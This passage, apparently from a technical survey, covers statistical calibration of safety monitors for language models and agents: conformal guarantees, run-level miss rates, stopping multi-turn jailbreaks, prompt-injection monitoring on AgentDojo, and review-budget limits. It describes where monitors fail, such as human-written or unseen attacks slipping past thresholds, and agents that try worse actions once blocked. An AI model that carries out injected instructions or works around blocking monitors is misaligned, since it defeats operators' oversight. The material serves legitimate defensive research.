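Selective risk suits the choice between a cheap and an expensive language model, because the cheap one fails often. *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) routed questions to either Mixtral-8x7B or GPT-4, which cost 24.5 times as much per question. A small classifier estimated from each question whether it was safe to send to Mixtral. A question counted as unsafe if Mixtral got it wrong and GPT-4 got it right. Uddin and Bauer then chose the threshold that sent the most questions to Mixtral while the Clopper-Pearson bound on the unsafe share of those questions still met the target, with δ = 10%.

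| Test | Target | Method | Sent to Mixtral | Unsafe among these | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 30% | Clopper-Pearson bound | 37% | 28.0% | 35% |
| School mathematics | 30% | Tuned on validation data | 60% | 31.7% | 58% |
| General knowledge | 20% | Clopper-Pearson bound | 90% | 19.1% | 87% |
| General knowledge | 20% | Tuned on validation data | 93% | 19.6% | 90% |

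The 87% saving is less impressive than it looks because only 21.6% of the general knowledge questions were unsafe. Sending every question to Mixtral would have come close to the 20% target.

The claimed guarantee is also doubtful. Uddin and Bauer tried many thresholds without correcting for their number. This is safe for the miss rate but not for selective risk, which can rise or fall as the threshold increases. They found that the risk moved in the expected direction in more than 99% of steps, but that doesn't remove the problem. A single split of the data also can't show how often the method fails. They mention testing thresholds in a fixed order as a stricter alternative.

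They also give a useful test of whether a target is within reach. In a monitor's terms, the share of harmless cases that it clears, divided by the share of violations that it clears, must be at least

$$C = \frac{\pi\,(1-r)}{(1-\pi)\,r}.$$

For Mixtral, C was 1.28 in mathematics and 1.10 in general knowledge. For Code Llama 34B, which did badly on general knowledge, it was 10.9, far higher than the paper's simple classifier could achieve. In the running example, with a 1% limit on selective risk, C is only 0.1. Random scores give a ratio of 1, so even a monitor that scores at random meets this requirement.

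### Delegating from a probe to an expert monitor

Escalating the cases in the middle of the score range assumes that those are the cases where a second opinion helps. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) predict that benefit directly. They measure how much more probability an expert model gives to the correct label than a low-compute probe does. They train a second probe to predict this difference from the monitored model's activations, and call the expert only when the prediction exceeds a threshold.

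Escalating when a second probe predicts that consulting the expert would help can catch violations that a two-threshold monitor would confidently clear. In one conversation, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The first probe wrongly rated it as low-stakes, with such high confidence that a rule based on uncertainty wouldn't have escalated it. The second probe predicted that consulting the expert would help, and the expert rated the conversation correctly.

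Pona and colleagues tested the method on conversations and medical texts, half of them labelled high-stakes. They chose the threshold with Learn then Test, which can guarantee either a minimum accuracy or a limit on how often the system calls the expert. In one experiment, they used the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 as the expert, required at least 80% accuracy with δ = 10%, and repeated the calibration on 500 random splits.

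| | Learn then Test | Same data, no statistical test |
|---|---|---|
| Splits in which accuracy fell below 80% | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Splits in which the method found a threshold | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Average share of cases sent to the expert | 45.2% | 20.8% |
| Average accuracy | 82.3% | 80.3% |

The guarantee held, but in a third of the splits the method couldn't certify any threshold, and when it could, it called the expert more than twice as often. The expert also has to be good enough. When Pona and colleagues used a small model that was worse than the probe as the expert, sending it every case lowered accuracy to the small model's level. Their method limited the loss by calling the small model on only about 35% of cases, even when the budget allowed more.

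When violations are rare, accuracy has much the same weakness as selective risk, because a monitor that flags nothing is nearly always right. Balanced test data prevent this, but 80% accuracy on such data still allows a miss rate of up to 40% if there are no false alarms. To limit the miss rate, an operator could keep the second probe and calibrate its threshold on violations alone, counting as a miss every violation that the whole system clears. Calling the expert more often might then increase the misses, since the expert can overrule a correct flag. The operator would therefore need Learn then Test instead of the umbrella algorithm.

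## Guarantees for whole conversations and agent runs

The running example counts single actions, but operators usually want to know about whole runs, such as whether a conversation ended in a jailbreak or whether an agent did damage while fixing a bug. A monitor scores each run many times, and operators commonly flag the run as soon as one score reaches the threshold. A limit that holds for single steps may then fail by a wide margin for runs, so the operator has to decide what counts as one case before choosing a threshold.

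### From step errors to run errors

Longer runs have more chances to trigger a false alarm. If a monitor flags a share p of harmless steps and the scores are independent, it raises an alarm somewhere in a harmless run of T steps with probability

$$1-(1-p)^T.$$

Gao calculates that, with independent scores, a 5% false alarm rate per step becomes a 22.6% chance of at least one false alarm over 5 steps, 40.1% over 10 and 64.2% over 20. Scores within a run usually aren't independent, and then the rate per run can be anywhere from p to Tp (capped at 100%), where p is the rate per step and T is the number of steps. Suppose the coding agent in the running example works in runs of 20 actions. The threshold of 2.055 flags 2% of harmless actions, so with independent scores it would interrupt about a third of harmless runs.

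To bound misses, the operator first has to define a missed run. The three definitions in use each reduce a run to a single number, its run score, and the monitor misses the run if that score is below the threshold.

| The monitor catches a run if it | Run score | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|
| raises an alarm at any point | highest score in the run | the operator can still prevent the harm after the run |
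| raises an alarm by the first violation | highest score up to and including that violation | an alarm ends the run |
| flags every violation | lowest score among the violations | the monitor blocks single actions and the run continues |

A run's score never rises from one row to the next, so stricter definitions need lower thresholds for the same target. Once each violating run has a score, the earlier rules apply unchanged, with n as the number of violating runs.

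Under the two more lenient definitions, a false alarm can count as catching a violation. Suppose each run has 200 actions and only the last is a violation. With independent scores, a threshold of 2.58 would meet a 5% limit on missed runs even though it fails to flag 13% of violations, because the monitor raises a false alarm before the violation in about 62% of these runs. If every alarm ends the run, those violations never happen, but the protection comes from stopping most long runs. If a reviewer dismisses the false alarm and lets the agent continue, 13% of the violations go through, so an operator who works this way should calibrate on the score of the violation itself.

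### Why steps from one run are not separate cases

Counting every violating step as a separate calibration case can break the guarantee, even though it would give an operator with few violating runs more data. Suppose 100 violations come from ten runs, and all ten violations in a run get the same score. The umbrella algorithm uses the second-lowest of the 100 scores, which is the score of the lowest-scoring run. The miss rate exceeds 5% whenever none of the ten runs falls in the lowest-scoring 5% of the distribution. This happens with probability $0.95^{10}$, or 60%. The binomial formula gives 3.7% because it treats the 100 violations as independent.

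The average guarantee fails too. Its threshold is the fifth-lowest score, which again comes from the lowest-scoring run, so the expected miss rate is 1/11, or 9.1%, instead of 4.95%. Labelling more steps from the same ten runs wouldn't help. With 100 violations per run, the umbrella algorithm would treat the violations as 1,000 separate cases, allow 38 misses, and set the same threshold.

Scores in real runs vary more than this, so the error is usually smaller, but the operator can't tell how much smaller. The safe approach is to use one score per run, or one randomly chosen violation from each run.

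The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) gives the example of a developer who picks each attacker at random from a fixed pool. Attackers change tactics during a conversation, so its turns aren't exchangeable, but the conversations are. However, if one attacker supplies ten conversations that all use the same trick, the conversations are no longer exchangeable either.

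### Two routes to a 5% limit over 20 steps

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes two ways to limit the chance that an agent run contains a missed violation. Both give a guarantee that holds on average.

The operator can split the limit across the steps. If the monitor misses a share r of violations, the chance of missing at least one in a run of H steps is at most the sum of the chances at each step:

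$$P(\text{some violation missed}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} P(\text{violation at step } t)\; r \;\le\; H r.$$

For a 5% limit over 20 steps, r must be at most 0.25%. Conformal risk control can meet this target only if 1/(n+1) ≤ 0.25%, which requires at least 399 violations in the calibration set.

Alternatively, the operator can calibrate on whole runs, using the lowest score among each run's violations. The target stays at 5%, and 19 runs are enough.

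| | Limit split across 20 steps | Whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| Target miss rate | 0.25% per violation | 5% per run |
| Minimum for an average guarantee | 399 violations | 19 violating runs |
| Minimum for a high-confidence guarantee, δ = 5% | 1,197 violations | 59 violating runs |

The gap is even wider if the calibration violations must come from different runs to be exchangeable with future ones. Splitting the limit then takes 399 runs instead of 19.

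Splitting can also lead to a worse threshold, depending on how the scores within a run are related. Suppose the distributions in the running example are known and a run contains 20 violations. Splitting the limit requires a threshold of 0.89, which flags 18.6% of harmless actions. If the 20 scores are independent, calibrating on whole runs gives almost the same threshold, because each violation is a separate chance of a miss. Ray simulated independent steps with a 5% target and found missed violations in 4.86% of runs, so splitting was only slightly stricter than necessary. But if all 20 scores in a run are identical, calibrating on whole runs gives a threshold of 2.055, which flags only 2% of harmless actions. The operator doesn't need to know how the scores are related, because the calibration runs already reflect this.

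The last step of the inequality assumes that every action might be a violation. If runs contain two violations on average, the middle expression is only 2r. An operator who is sure of that average could then aim for 2.5% per violation instead of 0.25%.

Ray states the whole-run guarantee for all runs, including harmless ones, which can never count as missed. When violating runs are rare, this has the same flaw as calibrating on all traffic. To limit the miss rate, the 19 runs must all contain violations.

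### One threshold on a running score

Schirmer and colleagues tested the simplest monitor of this kind. After each step, an external model scores the output so far, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time a score reaches a fixed threshold. They set the threshold to meet either an average or a high-confidence guarantee, and counted a run as caught if the monitor raised an alarm at any point.

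Their first test used MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, and treated a wrong final answer as the violation. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. A model trained to judge mathematical reasoning scored each step. The main experiments limited the false alarm rate, the share of correct solutions that the monitor flagged. Both versions stayed within their limits, and when they caught a wrong solution, they did so about halfway through on average.

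A separate experiment, also on MATH, set the threshold from the wrong solutions to limit missed detections. The miss rate stayed within the chosen limits, but strict limits caused many false alarms, more for Claude than for Mistral. Schirmer and colleagues connect this to Claude's larger share of correct solutions. The false alarm rate counts only correct solutions, so a larger share of them can't raise it directly, but a model that is rarely wrong provides fewer wrong solutions for calibration, which forces a more cautious threshold. Claude's mistakes may also be harder for the scoring model to detect.

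They compared their monitor with e-valuator, a method that Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues published in 2025. It tracks how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one:

$$M_t = \frac{p(s_1,\dots,s_t \mid \text{failed run})}{p(s_1,\dots,s_t \mid \text{successful run})}.$$

In successful runs, the average of $M_t$ stays at 1 however long they last. By Ville's inequality, raising an alarm when $M_t$ reaches 20 therefore flags at most one in 20, or 5%, of successful runs. The operator doesn't have to know the length of a run in advance.

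In practice, e-valuator has to estimate the ratio by training a classifier for each step. With Mistral, it exceeded its false alarm limits of 5% and 10%. A second version sets the alarm level from held-out successful runs. It stayed within its limits and caught about as many wrong solutions as the high-confidence threshold, but later.

Neither version of e-valuator limits missed detections. Its guarantee applies only to successful runs, so a failed run whose scores look like those of a successful one may never trigger an alarm.

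Schirmer and colleagues also tested the monitors on harmful text, again limiting only false alarms. On conversations in which people had tried to make a model misbehave, the monitors used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, and caught fewer than 80% of the successful attacks. On another dataset, they used a classifier trained to detect harm as each word appears and caught nearly all harmful replies. The quality of the scores mattered far more than the calibration method. On MATH, with a false alarm limit of about 30%, monitoring the probabilities that Mistral gave to its own words took little compute but caught only about half of its wrong solutions, compared with over 90% for the external model.

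The single threshold also doesn't adjust if scores tend to rise or fall during a run. If they rise even in harmless runs, a threshold low enough to catch early violations will flag many harmless late steps. Schirmer and colleagues suggest future work on setting a separate threshold for each step.

### Stopping a conversation before the jailbreak

Conf-Guard applies a guarantee on missed violations to attacks that unfold over several turns and start with requests that look harmless. It scores the conversation after the model writes each reply but before the user sees that reply. If the score reaches the threshold, Conf-Guard ends the conversation and withholds the reply.

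The calibration set consists of attack conversations, each labeled with the first reply that amounts to a jailbreak. Conf-Guard must raise its alarm by that reply, so an attack's run score is the highest score up to and including that reply. Conformal risk control then sets the threshold from these run scores.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the calibration attacks and the next attack are exchangeable, and the scoring method was chosen independently of them, then

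$$P(\text{the next attack is stopped in time}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The proof is the same as for conformal risk control, which applies because lowering the threshold can only make the alarm come earlier. The guarantee therefore holds on average.

A variant decides before the model replies whether to stop the conversation, which avoids computing a reply that nobody should see. It has to stop the conversation no later than the first malicious prompt.

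To stop fewer harmless conversations, Zhang and colleagues combined the output of existing jailbreak classifiers with a turn's average distance from the five most similar turns in a collection of harmless conversations, which measures how unusual the turn is. They either added the two scores or calibrated a separate stopping rule for each. Ending the conversation when either rule fires needs no correction, because this never happens later than under one rule alone. Ending it only when both have fired requires calibrating each rule to α/2, since either one might fire too late.

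Most of the test data came from one language model attacking another with 13 strategies across ten topics. The rest combined attacks written by human red-teamers with ordinary chatbot conversations. For each source of attacks, the target model ran either normally or with instructions that made it easier to jailbreak. Six datasets, the two decision times and up to seven classifiers gave 78 configurations. Zhang and colleagues found no violations of the guarantee, apart from small dips that chance could explain. Many configurations share the same conversations, so this is much weaker evidence than 78 independent tests.

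They also calibrated with only 15, 30, 45 or 60 attacks instead of the full 416, and the guarantee still held. With 60 attacks, the results were very close to those with 416. But a small calibration set limits how low the target α can be. With 15 attacks, α can't go below 1/16, or 6.25%, unless the monitor ends every conversation at the start.

To compare scoring methods, Zhang and colleagues set thresholds that stopped 5% of harmless conversations and measured how many attacks still succeeded. The table shows the results when the monitor decides after each reply.

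| Attacks | Target model | Best existing classifier | Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | normal | 31.4% | 19.8% |
| Human-written | easier to jailbreak | 56.2% | 47.2% |
| Gemini | normal | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemini | easier to jailbreak | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT | normal | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT | easier to jailbreak | 3.8% | 3.4% |

The comparison slightly favours the existing classifiers, because the table picks the best one for each dataset after the fact, while Zhang and colleagues chose Conf-Guard's scoring method on separate data. Even so, Conf-Guard improved on them mainly for human-written attacks, which were also by far the hardest to stop. Getting attack success on those down to 5% would mean stopping many more than 5% of harmless conversations. An operator who calibrated on the automated attacks would get a much less cautious threshold, and exchangeability would fail as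 soon as human attackers arrived. (In a test with attack strategies missing from the calibration set, the guarantee held in most cases but not all.)

More context didn't reliably improve the scores. LlamaGuard-3, one of the two classifiers that could read the earlier turns, let through more attacks on five of the six datasets when it was given those turns. On the Gemini attacks against the more easily jailbroken model, attack success rose from 47.6% without the earlier turns to 73.1% with them.

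### Several checks in a row

A monitor can also use a different check at each stage of a run. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Doomed from the Start* to save computing power. After each of an agent's first six rounds, a probe predicts whether the agent will fail its task. If the predicted risk is high enough, the system aborts the run.

The guarantee limits the share of successful runs that the system aborts, which for a monitor corresponds to the false alarm rate. It does not limit how many failing runs get through.

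The share of successful runs that a series of checks lets continue depends on each check's limit and on whether the checks abort the same runs. If two checks each let 98% of successful runs continue, together they let 98% continue when they abort the same runs, but only 96% when they abort different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore treated each check's limit as a setting to optimise. They tried 46,656 combinations of limits, using exact binomial bounds to set the thresholds for each combination. They then chose the combination that saved the most computation on validation data while keeping enough successful runs. To allow for luck in the search, they required the share kept on those data to exceed the target by two percentage points.

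They tested three small language models as agents in a crafting game and a simulated online shop. With a target of keeping 90% of successful runs, the series of checks saved up to 60.2% of the generated text in the game and 54.9% in the shop. For the same agents, the best single check saved 40.1% and 8.3%. With a 95% target, the savings from the series fell to 45.0% and 41.5%.

The average share of successful runs kept was close to the target throughout, but the search doesn't guarantee that the target will be met. One set of tests used 20 random splits at each of eight targets. The series fell short in up to four splits per target, and in up to 12 without the extra margin.

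To get a real guarantee, Ruan and colleagues propose freezing the whole series and testing it once on new data, which removes the need to correct for the search. The test needs at least 149 successful runs to certify with 95% confidence that the series keeps 98% of such runs.

The same approach works for a monitor that limits misses. The operator freezes all the checks, applies them to new violating runs, and counts a miss whenever the system as a whole raises no alarm.

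Whether misses or false alarms accumulate depends on how the checks are combined. If a single check can raise an alarm, the system misses a violation only when every check misses it, so its miss rate is no higher than the lowest miss rate among the checks, but false alarms accumulate. If every check must flag a violation before the system raises an alarm, misses accumulate instead. This happens when a language model can cancel a probe's alarm.

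### An audit of false alarms per task

Gao examined what happens when an operator chooses thresholds by task instead of by individual score. The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text returned by an agent's tools contains malicious instructions. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each case ten times. Monitors scored every attempt just after the agent read the malicious text, to predict whether the agent would carry out the instructions.

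Gao treated each whole case as one unit. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any of its safe attempts and as a detection if it flagged any unsafe one, so a case could be both. Gao set thresholds from 100 calibration cases with safe attempts, using a high-confidence guarantee on false alarms. The test set had 75 cases with at least one safe attempt and 38 with at least one unsafe attempt.

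| Monitor | Cases caught, 5% setting | False alarms, 5% setting | Cases caught, 10% setting | False alarms, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and task information | 2 of 38 | 2.7% | 22 of 38 | 20.0% |
| Activations at the last word | 2 of 38 | 0% | 20 of 38 | 18.7% |
| Text and last-word activations combined | 1 of 38 | 0% | 22 of 38 | 20.0% |
| Activations averaged over the request | 0 of 38 | 0% | 4 of 38 | 0% |

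The last monitor, the probe, caught nothing at the 5% setting despite its AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts. Its threshold had to be above the highest-scoring safe attempt in nearly every case, and a case can have up to ten safe attempts, so the threshold ended up above all the unsafe attempts too. When Gao recalculated the results with fewer attempts per case, the text monitor caught 36% of unsafe cases at the 5% setting with one attempt, 19% with three and 5% with ten. The cases included also changed with the number of attempts, so the decline isn't due only to the extra attempts. But it shows why a detection rate measured on single attempts can't be applied to an agent that retries.

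The other three monitors caught far more at the 10% setting, but with nearly twice the intended false alarms. If calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the last-word monitor would have only about a 0.2% chance of raising 14 or more false alarms in 75 cases. The difference between the two sets of cases is therefore a more plausible explanation than an unlucky calibration set. At the 5% setting, all of the text monitor's detections and false alarms occurred in tasks involving the chat program Slack, so its false alarm rate was 14% on those tasks, though low overall.

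Gao had planned for at least 40 unsafe cases but fell two short, and labels the test as having too little data. The shortfall hardly affects the main finding, because two more cases couldn't turn zero, one or two detections into a useful rate. But the audit covers only one small agent and one type of attack, so it doesn't show that probes generally fail on agents.

In two other settings, monitors with high AUROCs still missed many targets at the 5% setting. The monitor for high-stakes messages (AUROC 0.957) caught only 64% of its targets, and the one for predicting refusals (AUROC 0.935) caught 72%. In a third setting, an agent working in a web browser, the calibration data covered only 23 independent task templates with safe runs. Even a 10% limit would have required 29 templates, so Gao set no threshold.

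### When blocking changes what the agent does next

All these calibration methods use records of past runs, which the operator usually collected while the monitor wasn't blocking anything. When the monitor does block an agent, the agent may give up, find a harmless alternative or try something worse.

Ray uses two imaginary systems to prove that records of unblocked runs aren't enough to settle the question. In both, a run has two steps, and the monitor gives every action the same score. The first action is a violation with probability q. If the monitor allows the first action, the second is always harmless. If the monitor blocks it, system A still proposes a harmless second action, but system B proposes a violation with probability p.

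Without blocking, the two systems behave identically, so no analysis of their records can tell them apart. To let no violation through, the monitor must block the first action in both, because the score can't identify the harmless ones. In system A it can then allow the second action, while in system B it has to block that too. The expected number of harmless actions blocked per run is

$$1-q \;\text{ in system A}, \qquad (1-q)+(1-p) \;\text{ in system B}.$$

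With q = 10% and p = 50%, the two values are 0.9 and 1.4. An operator who assumed system A and blocked only the first action would let a violation through in half of system B's runs.

Ray ran a Qwen2.5-7B agent on AgentDojo with and without a monitor that blocked suspicious tool calls, to test whether real agents react to blocking. The comparison covered 389 pairs of runs, each with the same task and attack. With a 3-billion-parameter monitor, 34 attacks succeeded only without blocking, and five succeeded only with it. With a 7-billion-parameter monitor, which blocked far fewer calls, 29 attacks succeeded only without blocking, and 22 succeeded only with it. If blocking removed attacks and left the runs otherwise unchanged, no attack could succeed only with blocking.

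Ray takes these 22 cases as proof of feedback, but chance could explain a good part of them. Without a monitor, 45 attacks on these tasks succeeded in an earlier experiment and 38 in the paired one, so the agent's behaviour varied between runs even when nothing had changed. The 3-billion-parameter monitor clearly helped overall, though in the earlier experiment it blocked 78% of all tool calls to achieve a similar reduction.

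A monitor that takes earlier blocks into account can block far fewer harmless actions than one with a fixed threshold, for the same rate of missed violations. Ray calculated this for a simple model in which a blocked agent makes one more attempt. The second attempt always gets the same score, but it is a violation 60% of the time if the blocked action had a high score and 2% of the time if it had a low one. To keep the share of runs with a missed violation at 5%, a single threshold would block an average of 1.14 harmless actions per run, while the best policy with memory would block 0.55. Finding that policy requires knowing how the agent responds to being blocked, which is hard to determine for a real agent.

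An operator can avoid feedback within a run by ending the run at the first alarm, as Conf-Guard does. The monitor doesn't intervene before that alarm, so until then the run unfolds as it would have without a monitor. Records of unblocked runs therefore show whether a violation would have occurred before the alarm. The user or agent can still start a new run and try something else.

If the monitor blocks single actions and lets the agent continue, the operator needs test runs with blocking switched on. Lowering the threshold changes what the agent tries next, which might lead to more missed violations. Conformal risk control and the umbrella algorithm therefore no longer apply, but Learn then Test still works. The operator lists candidate thresholds, runs the agent on the same random sample of attack scenarios at each threshold, and counts the scenarios in which a violation gets through. With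 20 thresholds, the Bonferroni correction requires at least 117 scenarios, or 2,340 runs. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order reduces the minimum to 59 scenarios.

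## False alarms and the capacity to review them

An operator can always meet a limit on missed violations by having the monitor flag everything. The calibration rules do this when the calibration data contain too few violations, and their guarantees still hold. A guarantee is therefore of little use until the operator knows how many harmless cases the monitor flags to meet it.

Those false alarms can keep an agent from completing its tasks. When Ray ran a tool-using agent on a set of workspace tasks, no attack succeeded even without a monitor. A strict monitor blocked 85% of the agent's tool calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 26% to 16%.

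### What a 5% miss rate costs

Suppose, as in the running example, that harmless scores follow N(0,1) and scores for violations follow N(d,1). The separation d is the distance between the two averages. Write $z_\alpha$ for the number of standard deviations below its mean at which a normal distribution has a share α of its values still lower, so $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for 5% and 2.326 for 1%. The threshold that misses exactly α is $d - z_\alpha$, and the false alarm rate there is

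$$F = 1-\Phi(d - z_\alpha),$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The table gives this rate for three monitors, with the number of false alarms a month in the running example.

| Separation | AUROC | False alarms at a 5% miss rate | False alarms at a 1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 36% (361,000) | 63% (627,000) |
| 3 | 0.98 | 9% (88,000) | 25% (250,000) |
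| 3.7 | 0.996 | 2% (20,000) | 8.5% (85,000) |

Despite its AUROC of 0.92, this monitor has to flag more than a third of all harmless actions to miss only 5% of violations. Reducing the miss rate from 5% to 1% lowers every monitor's threshold by 0.68 standard deviations. This quadruples the best monitor's false alarms but less than doubles those of the weakest, because the weakest was already flagging so many harmless actions.

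An operator can also fix both error rates and calculate how well the score must separate violations from harmless actions. Under this model the separation must be at least $z_\alpha + z_F$. Ray recommends stating targets as such a pair, for example a miss rate of at most 5% while blocking at most 10% of harmless actions, which requires a separation of 2.9 if scores are normal. Real scores may not be normal, so the operator still has to measure the false alarm rate at the chosen threshold.

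### Too few violations or too weak a score

A vacuous threshold, one that flags everything, can result from too few labelled violations or from a poor monitor. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to know which one is the cause.

Ray had 23 language models rate 132 instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark for how likely they were to break a policy. Of these instructions, 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were the goals of injected attacks. The models were given only the instruction, without the tool calls around it, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. Ray split the instructions in half 500 times, each time setting each model's threshold on one half with the average rule and measuring the errors on the other.

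At a 5% target, every judge's threshold blocked everything, because the average guarantee needs 19 violations and half of the 35 is only 17 or 18. Even a perfect judge would have had the same threshold.

At the looser targets of 10%, 20% and 30%, only one of the 69 thresholds blocked everything, but many still blocked a large share of harmless items. With a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B, an open model with an AUROC of 0.81, missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of harmless items. If its scores were normally distributed, a judge with that AUROC would block about 51% of harmless items at a miss rate of exactly 10%, however many violations the operator had labelled. Most of the 78% is therefore probably due to the judge's weak scores, and the rest to the small sample and tied scores.

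A smaller test by Ray, on 60 labelled tool calls, separates the two causes more clearly. The table shows the share of harmless calls that each of four judges blocked.

| Judge's AUROC | 5% target | 10% target | 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.92 | 100% | 58% | 15% |
| 0.98 | 100% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.998 | 100% | 4% | 0% |

At the 5% target, even a nearly perfect judge blocks everything, and only more labelled violations would change that. At the 10% target, the sample is large enough for a good judge to block almost no harmless cases, so the false alarm rates of 58% and 100% arise because the judges' scores don't separate violations from harmless cases well enough. Collecting more violations would help little for the judge with an AUROC of 0.53, which is hardly better than guessing.

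### Scores with too few values

Ray also tested judges on AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks, where sample size is much less of a problem. At a target miss rate of 10%, the judge with the highest AUROC, 0.94, missed only 3% of violations but still blocked 38% of harmless tasks. At a 20% target, it missed 16% of violations and blocked 16% of harmless tasks. The judge seems to have had no threshold with a miss rate close to 10%.

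The likely cause is tied scores, which make the miss rate move in jumps. A cautious rule stops before the jump that would break the limit. Ray's judges could give any whole-number score from 0 to 100, but the results suggest that some used only a few. On AgentHarm, a 3-billion-parameter model missed 1% of violations and blocked 61% of harmless tasks whether the target was 10%, 20% or 30%. Close to 30% of the violations must have had the same score, so even the 30% target was too strict for the monitor to let them all through.

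A monitor that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" has a single useful operating point. Llama Guard 3, which Ray tested in this form, missed 46% of the AgentDojo attacks and flagged 10% of the harmless tasks. To miss fewer attacks with the same monitor, an operator would have to flag every task.

A threshold can meet a limit on false alarms trivially by flagging nothing, just as it can meet a limit on missed violations by flagging everything. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to warn, while an agent is still working, that its run will fail. They set each threshold to flag at most 10% of successful runs. Their main monitor, a neural network with finely graded scores, caught between 56% and 93% of failing runs on average, depending on the benchmark. For comparison, they trained 48 finite automata, which are simple models that move among at most 64 states and have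 one risk score per state. Of these, 25 never raised an alarm on any test run.

Huang and colleagues traced the cause in a related group of automata for web-browsing tasks. The limit allowed at most 12 of the 136 successful calibration runs to score above the threshold, but between 15 and 62 of the 136 passed through the riskiest state. Flagging that state would have broken the limit, and any threshold low enough to flag another state would have flagged that one too. Poor ranking wasn't the cause, since these automata kept at least 90% of the neural network's score on a standard measure of ranking quality. On another benchmark, increasing the number of states from about a dozen to 80 or more reduced the number of silent automata from 13 to one, with little change in ranking quality.

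Ties also cause software errors. Huang and colleagues used a rule that puts the threshold just above a tied score. Their first version compared numbers at a lower precision, which rounded away the tiny gap, so it flagged the tied runs. For several automata, this inflated both the false alarm rate and the share of failing runs caught.

An operator with a coarse score can look for a finer one before collecting more labels. The probability that a model assigns to the word "unsafe" varies more smoothly than its verdict, and averaging the scores of several judges gives values between the original ones. Ray's average of three judges had an AUROC of 0.839, compared with 0.814 for the best single judge, although a difference that small could be due to chance.

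### When the review queue is longer than the budget

Suppose the operator in the running example can review 5,000 actions a month. At the threshold for a 5% miss rate, the monitor flags about 21,000. If the reviewers pick 5,000 of these at random, they see only 24% of the violations in the queue, and 77% of all violations go unexamined. The monitor's miss rate is still 5%, because the guarantee covers only whether violations are flagged, not whether anyone reviews them.

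Reviewers do much better if they rank the actions by score and review the top 5,000, which are those scoring above about 2.64. These include roughly 855 violations and 4,145 harmless actions, so the effective miss rate is about 14%. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other way of choosing 5,000 actions from these scores would catch more violations, so a 5% miss rate is not achievable with this monitor and this review budget.

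The general condition is easy to check. Let $N_H$ and $N_V$ be the numbers of harmless actions and violations in a month, B the review budget and $F(t_\alpha)$ the false alarm rate at the highest threshold that misses at most α. The target is feasible only if

$$N_H\,F(t_\alpha) + N_V\,(1-\alpha) \le B.$$

In the running example, the left side is about 20,900, more than four times the budget. The actual gap is wider because the operator doesn't know $t_\alpha$ and has to allow for sampling error. With 100 labelled violations, the high-confidence rule typically raises 58,000 false alarms a month.

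With a fixed number of reviews, the threshold also changes with traffic. If traffic doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, the effective miss rate rises from 14% to 22%, even though the monitor has not changed. The operator can rank a whole month's actions only when review can wait. To stop actions before they run, the operator has to fix a threshold in advance and leave spare review capacity for busy days.

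These figures assume that reviewers recognise every violation they see. In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, testers blocked about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were programmers interrupted during another task, so trained reviewers should do much better. But the decline suggests that a review budget should be based on how many cases people can examine attentively, which may be far fewer than they can click through.

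### Closing the gap

The cleanest solution is a score that better separates violations from harmless actions. To catch 950 violations with 5,000 reviews, the monitor can flag at most 0.4% of harmless actions, which requires a separation of 4.3 instead of 3.7. This would raise the AUROC from 0.996 to 0.999, a difference few evaluations could detect.

A second monitor can clear false alarms before anyone sees them, but each violation it clears counts as a miss. If it clears 2% of the violations that reach it, keeping the total miss rate at 5% means the first monitor flags about 34,000 harmless actions, and the second has to clear 88% of those to fit the review budget. The second check in Anthropic's coding monitor cleared 95% of the first check's false alarms, which would be enough. It also cleared 11% of the real oversteps that the first check had caught, and 4% of the synthetic attempts to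 leak data. If the second monitor clears 11% of the violations that reach it, no threshold on the first can bring the total miss rate down to 5%.

How many real detections a second stage loses depends partly on what the first stage passes to it. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested language models as the last step in pipelines that sort security alerts. In one group of pipelines, adding a Gemini model lowered the share of attacks caught from 53% to between 30% and 41%. In another group, where the detection stage passed on fewer false alarms and more of the evidence about each attack, Gemini 4 reduced false alarms from 13.3 to 3.3 a day and kept all 25 attacks that the detection stage had found. However, a sample of 25 is too small to rule out a loss of up to 11% with 95% confidence.

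The operator can also block the highest-scoring actions automatically and review only the rest. To fit the review budget at a 5% miss rate, the monitor in the running example would have to block everything above a score of about 2.17, including some 15,000 harmless actions a month. Reviewers would then read 5,000 actions to find about 13 violations, which is a poor use of their time. Whether 15,000 wrong blocks are tolerable depends on what a block does. In Claude Code, a wrong block usually leads to one retry, because the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user to step in.

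Another option is to send less traffic through the monitor. Claude Code skips the check for actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and for edits inside the project folder. In the running example, the operator would have to exempt about 80% of harmless actions. This works only if the exempt actions would have caused their share of the false alarms; if most of them would have scored low anyway, the queue hardly gets shorter. Any violation among the exempt actions also counts as a miss, even though it was never scored, so a calibration set that leaves such violations out will understate the miss rate.

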